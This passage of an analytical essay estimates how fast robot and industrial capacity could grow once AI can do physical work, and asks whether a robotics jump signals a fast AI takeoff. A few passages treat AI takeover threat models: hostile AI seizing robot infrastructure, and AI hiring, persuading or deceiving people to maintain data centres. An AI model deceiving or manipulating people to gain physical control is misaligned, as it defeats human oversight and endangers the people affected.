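This ratio leaves out the output of newly added machines. If new machines started producing immediately, capital would grow by 49% a year and double in 1.4 years. But some output must replace worn-out machines, and if a tenth of the capital wore out each year, doubling would take 1.8 years. Two years is therefore a fair starting point. Davidson and Hadshar add that big factories often take more than a year to build and that the ratio excludes labour costs, but they expect round-the-clock operation to make up for this. They then divide the doubling time by two to four for better management by AI, and arrive at a year or less. This factor is a guess, and the whole reduction from two years to one depends on it.

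The second estimate treats a humanoid as an investment. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours, and with very capable AI in control it might do twice as much per hour:

$40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), another Forethought paper, estimates six months using a similar method. Binder estimates six weeks, assuming a $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour.

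Davidson and Hadshar think a five-month doubling time is too short, because the $100,000 price includes only a small share of the factory's cost. If a manufacturer spreads that cost over ten years but the number of robots doubles every year, each year's growth needs new factories, and the share becomes ten times larger. At a two-year doubling time it is five times larger, while each robot has earned 4.8 times its price (the essay says six), so earnings roughly match costs. Building faster also raises costs, and doubling in five months would mean building a factory in weeks instead of the one to two years it takes now. These corrections give a doubling time of one to two years. AI might then halve the cost of a robot by doing the engineering and management that the price now pays for, which would bring the estimate back to about a year.

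The essay's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years". The slower figure seems more plausible for the first doublings, because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

The payback estimate also depends on a wage that robots would push down, since a robot earns $240,000 a year only while human workers set the price of physical labour. A short payback period is good evidence that investors would spend heavily on robots until the market filled up, but weaker evidence of how fast machines can physically make more machines.

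### How learning would shorten each doubling

If robot technology stood still, each doubling of the number of robots would take as long as the last. But in most industries, costs fall as producers make more, and if robots become half as hard to make, their number can double in half the time. Davidson and Hadshar found no reliable data on this for robots, so they looked at other industries. Halving costs takes 1 to 2.5 doublings of output in hardware, 2 to 10 in energy, and about 3 in the economy as a whole. They guess that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

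If that number is n, each doubling takes 2^(−1/n) times as long as the one before. Starting from one year, nine doublings, a 512-fold increase, would take:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for nine doublings | Time for the ninth alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 years | 1.4 days |
| 3 | 4.2 years | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 5.5 years | 4 months |
| No learning | 9 years | 1 year |

The formula eventually breaks down, because with n = 3 it allows endless doublings within 4.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar look for a physical limit in animals that have brains and copy themselves. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. They also calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ humanoids as energy-efficient as people, so energy would not stop growth early. They are more worried that one kind of capital, such as buildings, might get cheaper much more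 slowly than robots and hold back the rest.

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models a similar acceleration, in which firms accumulate data as they produce and use it to automate more tasks. If the stock of capital is fixed, growth stays finite. If firms also accumulate capital, output becomes unbounded within a finite time, even though each extra piece of data helps less than the last. Robots that learn from their own work fit this model well. The theorem doesn't establish whether output would become unbounded in five years or five hundred.

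### Growth rates from input-output tables

Both of Davidson and Hadshar's estimates treat industry as one lump, as though a food plant could make machine tools. The factories that make machinery hold only 6% of US manufacturing capital, by CEIC's figures. Binder's method keeps industries separate. It uses *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

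1. Take the 2017 US tables, and note what each industry uses up per dollar of output.
2. Add the buildings and equipment it needs per dollar of output, and how fast they wear out.
3. Replace the workers with robots and computing, at their cost.
4. Assume that all spare output goes into new capacity, and find the mix of industries that grows fastest without any of them running short of inputs.

An economy with two industries and invented numbers shows how this works. A dollar of machinery uses up 50 cents of steel and needs 60 cents' worth of machines in the workshop. A dollar of steel needs $2 worth of machines in the mill. Producing a dollar of machinery a year therefore takes

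0.60 + 0.50 × 2.00 = $1.60 of installed machines

Each year the economy can make machines worth 1 ÷ 1.60 = 62.5% of those it already has. If 10% wear out, the stock grows by 52.5% a year and doubles in about 1.3 years. With hundreds of industries, the same condition becomes x = (A + D + gB)x, where x lists each industry's output, A the materials it uses up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, B the capital it needs, and g the growth rate. John von Neumann showed how to find the largest possible g.

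Binder's article covers 402 industries, and the technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, covers 398. Doubling times, in years, lengthen as the assumptions become more realistic:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Plants run their current hours | Plants run day and night, with normal downtime |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
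| Mining gets harder and fossil fuels need replacing | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Factories and equipment take time to build | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The headline figure of one year thus applies to an economy that reinvests everything. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of its output and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out capital. Building many more factories now would be pointless because nobody could staff them. Robots would remove that limit, which is why Binder's growth rates are so much higher than any on record.

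Robots would make up only 1.4% of output in the fast-growing economy, against 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery. Once robots were good and cheap enough to replace workers, improving them further would add less than building faster would. Cost still matters, because in Binder's technical tables a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, though the article describes the effect on growth as not significant. Today's humanoids cost several times the $30,000 that Binder assumes, and their hands wear out.

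### Getting there from today's economy

The US economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery to grow this fast at once. Binder first considered a robot-run sector that starts from nothing and receives a fixed share of GDP as investment. If its capital grows at rate g, investors add a share f of GDP each year, and a dollar of yearly output requires v dollars of capital, the sector matches the size of the existing economy after

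T = ln(1 + g·v / f) ÷ g

With g = 0.6 and v = 3, the transition takes 4.5 years with 13% of GDP invested and 12.5 years with 0.1%. Binder's own figures are about five and twelve years. Investing 130 times as much makes the transition less than three times as fast, because most of the growth comes from compounding.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* repeats the exercise with 71 industries and keeps everyone's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because the country makes little of them now. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a big part of the economy and need a lot of capital. They double in 2.4 years if plants run day and night, or in about four years with construction time included. The next doubling takes about two more years. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions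 by the eighth.

These robot numbers are broadly in line with Epoch AI's ceilings on humanoid production for the first few years. But a table with 71 rows is too coarse to show a shortage of a part as specific as a robot's reducers. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the same problem for advanced chips, which need very complex factories with long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital required and that heavier investment can make up for long lead times, but conceded that a larger industry could hide a bottleneck. The reader's worry seems justified for the first few years, when some of the machine tools needed will not exist yet, however much is invested.

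### A jump before, after or without automated AI research

Davidson, Hadshar and Binder all start by assuming that AI can already do human cognitive work. Robots could become skilled before AI reaches that point, some time after, or only gradually.

| | Robotics jump first | AI automates AI research first | No robotics jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | Little direct change | Rapid progress, mostly on existing chips | Rapid progress until chips and power run short |
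| Chips and power | Robots and their supply chain get a head start | People build at first, then robots take over | People build throughout, with AI directing them |
| Dependence on human labour | Falls while people still lead AI research | Lasts for some years into the takeoff | Lasts much longer |
| Military and takeover risk | Very capable AI would find many robots already in place | Physical power catches up with software later | AI would act mainly through computers and people |

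If the robotics advance comes before AI takes over AI research, it does little for software at first, because writing code needs no physical labour. Robots could help build data centres and power stations, but only as fast as their own numbers grew. The head start in robot production matters more. If AI took over AI research three years after the advance, and parts makers had expanded as fast as Epoch AI thinks plausible, factories could by then be making 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. An intelligence explosion would then begin with a robot industry already past its slow early growth, making the takeoff shorter overall.

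That order also changes the risk of AI takeover. Davidson and Hadshar point out that many routes to takeover involve AI controlling new physical infrastructure. After an early jump in robotics, that infrastructure would already exist when AI became capable enough to seize it. But governments would have had a few years to learn how to license and secure robots while the AI running them was still fairly weak.

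Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate AI research first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in 2025 that training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before running into limits such as power. At the 4.5-fold yearly growth it reported, that would take about six years. During that time, software could improve quickly without robots. Fields that need slow or expensive experiments would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. After that, the supply of power plants and chip factories would limit progress, and robots able to build them would speed up AI as well as industry.

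The length of the middle period would depend on whether AI had to improve robot hardware or only learn to control existing robots. *Inference Magazine* takes the first view, and the reader who thought a superintelligent AI could simply pilot them takes the second. If the reader is right, AI that automated its own research would soon produce a sudden advance in robotics itself, and the delay would be only the time needed to build robots. Either way, AI would need people to build and repair its data centres for a few years, so a hostile AI would have to hire, persuade or deceive them.

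Without a jump, the delay could be very long. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) models an economy with one cognitive task and one physical task. Replacing an hour of human work takes 10¹⁴ computer operations for the cognitive task and 10²¹ for the physical one. With computing power growing by about 22% a year, machines take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92.

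The 80-year gap depends heavily on how fast computing grows. The physical task needs 10 million times more computing, so the gap in years is ln(10⁷) divided by the natural log of the yearly growth factor. If computing grew 2.5-fold a year, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives as the rate for hardware that runs AI models, the gap would be about 18 years. Adding the paper's tenfold yearly gain in efficiency would reduce it to five years. The factor of 10 million is only illustrative, and in this model a robotics jump would be a sudden fall in that factor.

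In such a world, the one-time gain from AI-directed workers might be the main source of physical growth for years. States would also still need people. Binder thinks governments' need for taxpayers and soldiers has supported political accountability, and that full automation would remove that need. Rulers with robots could be like rulers who live off oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

The military advantage from an early robotics jump depends on which stage of growth a country has reached. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. During the transition, the lead in electricity would be much smaller, less than 1.5 times if the first doubling takes four years. But machinery output would pull ahead far sooner, and it probably matters more for making drones and shells. In their Forethought conversation, Davidson and MacAskill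 discuss how having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, and whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI but win the race to expand industry. An authoritarian win in industry is most plausible if the robotics jump comes first, since much of the robot supply chain is in China.

### Objections and replies

Some tasks may resist automation. In a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so that even infinite output of some tasks leaves total output finite. The effect is easy to see if cognitive and physical work each account for half the economy and substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). With cognitive output C and physical output P measured relative to today, total output is

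Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

Infinite cognitive output with no change in physical output would only double the total. Binder answers that freed workers can move to whatever tasks are left. If people have to do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before workers run short, by which time AI will probably have learned the rest. This seems right, but the limit depends heavily on the share of tasks left to people. A robotics jump might reach folding and packing while leaving wiring, repair and precise assembly to people. If those jobs were a fifth of the work, output could grow only fivefold, and retraining people for them would take time.

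Companies may also be slow to adopt robots. Binder replies that a few years of delay are "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty over whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This argument fails for takeoff speed, which measures the time between powerful AI and a transformed world. If the first doubling of electricity takes four years, another three spent on permits, insurance and retooling would make the early takeoff almost twice as long.

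Natural resources look like a smaller problem. Mining is only about 1% of output, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that growth would barely slow even if worse deposits made copper and nickel mines two to three times as capital-intensive. Oil is the exception, because building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. When a reader objected that four hours is far too little storage for a reliable supply, Binder agreed, so the real slowdown would be larger unless nuclear power or another source made up the shortfall.

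Governments might ban the build-out, but Binder expects competition to defeat any ban, since a state or country that allowed robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours. This argument is stronger for the long run than for the first decade. Binder says an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, but at first it would need advanced chips and precision gears that only a few countries make, and those countries could slow everyone else if they agreed to.

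Another reader asked who would buy the output of an economy that doubles every year. One reply was that automated factories can keep buying from each other, and that arms races have no natural limit on spending. Binder also points out that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary customers could absorb at least three doublings.

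Binder's model contains no new ideas, but its economy can keep growing because it can manufacture workers. Economists often object that rich countries need new ideas to keep growing, but this holds for economies that can't manufacture workers. Holding technology fixed makes the estimate conservative, because today's factories include offices, canteens and driver's cabs that robots wouldn't use, and they use a lot of machinery to save labour. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers but less capital for each ton of steel, and would be the better design if labour were nearly free. After allowing for such changes, *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at four to eight months.

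Construction time becomes the main limit at these speeds. If machines could reproduce themselves at rate r per year but new ones took τ years to start work, the economy would grow at rate g, where g = r·e^(−gτ). With a three-month delay, r = 2 gives a doubling time of about six months. Making the machines twice as productive, so that r = 4, shortens the doubling time to 3.7 months, rather than halving it to three. At that stage, better robots would help most by putting up buildings faster.

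## Forecasts, and whether a robotics jump would be evidence of fast takeoff

Growth models apply once robots can replace manual workers, and forecasters disagree by a decade or more about when that will happen. Their forecasts also matter for judging takeoff speed, because a sharp improvement that hardly anyone expected that year would be evidence about AI, while one that most people had predicted would change few people's views.

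### Dates from Metaculus

When Denain and Rivière published their estimates of robot production in April 2026, they also released a series of robotics questions with Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of checkable events. The table lists some of the site's robotics questions, including some from outside that series.

| Question | Estimate | Date of estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
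| "When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?" | 30 March 2027 | October 2025 | 219 |
| Will a "general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks via video" sell for under $20,000 before 2030? | 74% | July 2026 | 112 |
| When will robots on sale "be able to build a personal computer on their own"? | 13 August 2030 | June 2026 | 19 |
| "When will a reliable and general household robot be developed?" | August 2032 | October 2025 | 53 |
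| When will general-purpose robots manage to "build a small house on their own"? | August 2032 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Will anyone "launch a $500 billion project aimed at scaling robot manufacturing" before 2031? | 80% | December 2026 | 31 |

Some of these estimates come from very few people. Only 19 answered Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. The household robot and the house-building robot are forecast for the same date, although building a house looks much harder. Forecasters may have become far more optimistic in the 14 months between the two estimates, or 16 people may be too few to give a reliable date.

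The Metaculus forecast for *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…* rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026, so optimism was growing before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that September. But the question depends in large part on price, and 1X already offers its Neo humanoid for $20,000. A robot could also learn a task from video and still do it badly.

A "general" household robot may also be limited in what it can do. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus (2024) predicted that a robot able to change a nappy would arrive in July 2041, nine years after the general household robot. Their range for the household robot was April 2029 to June 2038.

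Forecasters expect heavy use of robots that need no hands. They give a 25% chance that Russian or Ukrainian forces will deploy a million unmanned ground vehicles in a single year before 2031. Ukraine's use in 2026 is about 30,000, according to notes on the question, so it would have to grow 2.4-fold every year to reach a million in 2030. That is not far below the rate for American fighter planes in the Second World War.

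### Brooks's predictions and how he scores them

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will not happen before a given year. The last column comes from his mid-2026 review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's view in 2026 |
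|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | Not before 2030; by 2040, he hoped | Still open |
| A robot that gets around almost any US home, with its steps and clutter | Lab demonstration not before 2026, expensive product 2030, cheap product 2035 | No lab demonstration yet, so the product dates look too early |
| A robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | Not before 2028 | Correct |
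| A robot that carries a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | In use not before 2028 | Correct |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Still open |

Brooks scored the two 2028 predictions 18 months early, because he had seen no solid demonstration of either ability. He is probably right about both. But "not before 2028" would be equally correct if parcel robots arrived in 2028 or 2060, so his record is good evidence that companies promised too much but weak evidence about when robots will arrive.

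Brooks (2026) makes a newer prediction in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He adds that dexterity may improve markedly and still be pathetic, which makes the prediction hard to test. The same post gives a dozen reasons to doubt humanoid companies, including that their robots cannot get up after a fall and that all live demonstrations of robots handling objects are remote-controlled.

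Brooks's strongest argument is about adoption. He mocks a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, which would be roughly 13 million robots. Even if demand had surged at the end of 2027 and every factory expansion had gone well, the world's factories would probably have built fewer than that for all buyers by 2030.

His colleague Benjie Holson made the opposite mistake, expecting his 15 humanoid chores to take robots years. They completed 11 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Part of the surprise was how well robots could do without a sense of touch. Holson explained that a camera can see a rubber fingertip bend or a knife press into bread, and that the policy can infer the force from this much better than he had expected. The completed chores were only demonstrations, but he had doubted that robots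 would manage even those so soon.

### Expert surveys

Expert surveys mostly ask about AI in general, and their definitions can leave robots out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the June 2026 round of a regular expert panel, which defined artificial general intelligence by non-physical work only. The median date, assuming it happens at all, was 2050, but that date gives no information about robots.

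An earlier question from the same panel did include physical work. It offered several scenarios for 2030, and even in the slowest, quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, AI can do "relatively standard tasks" that people did in homes and factories in 2025. But when Rivière and Denain rated 11 handling jobs in early 2026, only one was a routine commercial service. No scenario fit a panelist who expected AI to write excellent software in 2030 and robots to stay clumsy, so we can't tell from the answers how many experts held that view.

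In a 2023 study published in *PLOS ONE*, 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan expected robots to be doing 39% of home chores by 2033, Verdict reported. At the end of 2026, the robots people buy for their homes vacuum floors and mow lawns.

In *AI 2027*, a forecast the AI Futures Project published as a story in April 2025, AI automates AI research first, and the resulting systems then direct a rapid build-up of robots. The build-up is a result of fast takeoff in that scenario, so the scenario does not require a robotics jump beforehand.

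Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress in general. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and reading their six-month promises as six to 18 months would have produced good forecasts.

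Applying that rule to robots would be a mistake. Software has lately advanced faster than forecast, but robots also need hardware, which has arrived later than companies promised. Foxconn promised a million robots and had deployed 40,000 two years after its deadline, and Tesla's customers are still waiting for Optimus.

### How roboticists reacted to Astra

Within two weeks of Astra's release, a video of it painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a robot arm costing about $150 had spread widely. An OpenAI employee had set up the demonstration, and Sam Altman reposted the video, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Wenli Xiao, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Astra a recording of a person doing a new task, and the arm did the task on the first attempt.

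Many researchers were impressed but unsure what it meant. Haoxiang You, a doctoral student at Yale, told Williams that Astra was "not very useful" yet but had "kind of shocked people". Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought one large model could eventually do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton disagreed, citing Astra's slow reactions and its size. Williams expects roboticists to use Astra to build simulations and training data whether or not it ever controls robots directly.

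The strongest reaction came from Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree. He said in October that his biggest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, and that robots might tidy a room on instruction by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He also predicted that GPT-7, which he expects next year, could completely solve robot control, according to 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026).

Founders of companies that train robot models were more guarded. 母 (2026), in *当GPT-6 能让机器人拿起筷子*, collected several of their views at a conference in Shanghai a week after the release. Xu Huazhe had tested Astra at his start-up. Earlier vision-language models had moved the arm near an object and then flailed, but Astra could pick up a chopstick from a table, turn it and hand it over. It could not push things with the chopstick, stack boxes or fold clothes. Xu called complex physical interaction the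 last position his industry still held.

Wang Qian, who runs the robot-model company X Square Robot, argued that OpenAI or Anthropic would have to collect physical data, build simulators and deal with hardware like everyone else, which would make each just another robotics company. Zhu Zheng of GigaAI was more pessimistic, saying specialised companies had one to two years to deliver what people expect of them.

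Almost three months after Astra's release, X Square's technical chief, Wang Hao, said opinion had split into three camps. One had given up and was building on general-purpose models, another expected large amounts of data to solve the problem quickly, and the third, which included his own company, was preparing for a long effort (胡 (2026), in *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了*). His colleague Gan Ruyi said Astra had changed their research less than outsiders imagined.

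These reactions follow commercial interest closely. Unitree mainly sells robot bodies, and a model that anyone can rent to control them would make those bodies more valuable. X Square sells the model that Astra might replace. Investment in Chinese robot start-ups fell in September, but the market had already been cooling, so Astra may not be the cause. Some measurements support the sceptics. In one test that 虎嗅网 describes, Astra took four hours and $55 of computing to put a pen in a pen holder, while a part-loading robot at BMW's factory has 37 seconds per cycle.

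### Why a jump might point to a fast takeoff

Astra's designers built it mainly for text, code and computer use. If it learned to steer a robot arm as a side effect, general ability can carry over to tasks a model wasn't trained for, and the same may happen in other fields. A forecaster who had assumed that each kind of work needs its own data and years of effort should then expect AI to spread through the economy faster than they had predicted.

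A jump would also be evidence against forecasting from trends within a field. The RoboDojo results partly support Amelia Michael's warning that a curve based on today's training methods could miss a jump. Astra's direct control moved the average score only about a month ahead of the specialised policies, but the trend for those policies gave no sign that Astra would lead on open-ended goals.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect on the world, someone will have built a slightly weaker one with a slightly smaller effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in a 2021 written exchange that trends tend to look smooth in hindsight but seldom let anyone predict when a new kind of ability will appear. A jump in robotics that earlier trends had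 not predicted would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

Christiano's answer to such cases was that jumps are most likely where few people have been trying hard. In a crowded, well-funded field, someone will already have taken each small step. Robot control fits this description, because robotics companies had used little computing power and small, old vision-language models. Christiano could therefore expect a sudden jump there and still expect steady progress at the frontier, where companies spend far more.

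### Why it might not

Catching up is easier than leading. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades, largely by adopting technology that richer countries already had, and this was not a sign that American growth was about to reach 10%. Similarly, if a robot improves tenfold by using a frontier model, that shows how far behind robotics was. It is much weaker evidence that the frontier model's successor will be ten times better.

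Some of Astra's skill may have come from ordinary but better-funded training on the task, rather than from ability carrying over. Several people in the industry told 胡 that OpenAI had spent heavily on data before the release, including robot data, which fits Playground's suspicion about tuning.

Even a real leap in skill would spread only as fast as factories could build robots, and Denain and Rivière think those robots would add little output in the first year. A jump in the laboratory could therefore be consistent with a slow takeoff if the physical economy were the slowest part of it.

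Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If robots become skilled several years before AI can do its own research, factories would expand and output would grow quickly but not explosively, making a four-year doubling more likely to come first. An early robotics jump could therefore bring the transformation forward and still make the takeoff slow by this definition.

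Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, uses a milestone that depends directly on robots. In the Asterisk conversation, she describes "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI systems that run enough mines, factories and robots to keep growing without human labour. Such systems would keep running and repair themselves even if a plague killed everyone. She treats this milestone as a late one. A robotics jump would remove one obstacle to it, but an intelligence explosion could be over before AI systems became self-sufficient.

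### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule turns these arguments into a number. Every figure here is made up for illustration. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to a fast takeoff and 70% to a slow one. They think a robotics jump is 60% likely if takeoff will be fast and 40% likely if it will be slow. Then robots jump:

P(fast, given a jump) = (0.30 × 0.60) ÷ (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.18 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 39%

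The change is modest because the jump was fairly likely either way. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, which is 1.5 here. If the person had thought a jump 95% likely in a fast world and 90% likely in a slow one, the same event would have moved them from 30% to 31%. Many Metaculus forecasters already expect very capable robots in the early 2030s, so a jump in 2031 would be weaker evidence than one in 2027.

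Knowing the cause of the jump would change the answer much more. Suppose a jump can come about in two ways. General ability might carry over to robots, with a chance of 47% in a fast world and 20% in a slow one. Or companies might collect enough robot data, with a chance of 25% in either world. If the two are independent, they reproduce the original likelihoods:

Fast: 1 − 0.53 × 0.75 ≈ 60%

Slow: 1 − 0.80 × 0.75 = 40%

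| What the person learns | Chance of this if fast | Chance of this if slow | Resulting chance of fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots jumped, cause unknown | 60% | 40% | 39% |
| Robots jumped, and general ability carried over | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| Robots jumped, but only because of robot data | 13% | 20% | 22% |
| Robots did not jump | 40% | 60% | 22% |

If a jump came only from robot data, the person would give fast takeoff the same probability as if there had been no jump. These assumptions make robot data equally likely to work whether or not takeoff is fast, so the only evidence is that general ability failed to carry over to robotics.

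Sudden gains in unrelated skills would be stronger evidence of fast takeoff. If the same model also leapt ahead at another lagging skill, such as running laboratory experiments by hand, the person might consider that combination 30% likely in a fast world and 5% likely in a slow one. That would raise their probability of a fast world from 30% to 72%. Astra's painting, benchmark scores and success with chopsticks are all signs of one underlying improvement, so counting them as three independent jumps, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would mistakenly raise the probability to 59%.

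Astra's case probably falls between the second and third rows. Its large improvement over GPT-5.5 through an identical interface suggests that general spatial ability explains much of the gain, and the reports of purchased robot data suggest that this data also helped. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely, and who counted Astra as a jump, would end up at about 36%. If a model matched Astra on real arms and its developer could show it had used no robot data, that person's estimate would rise most of the way to 50%.
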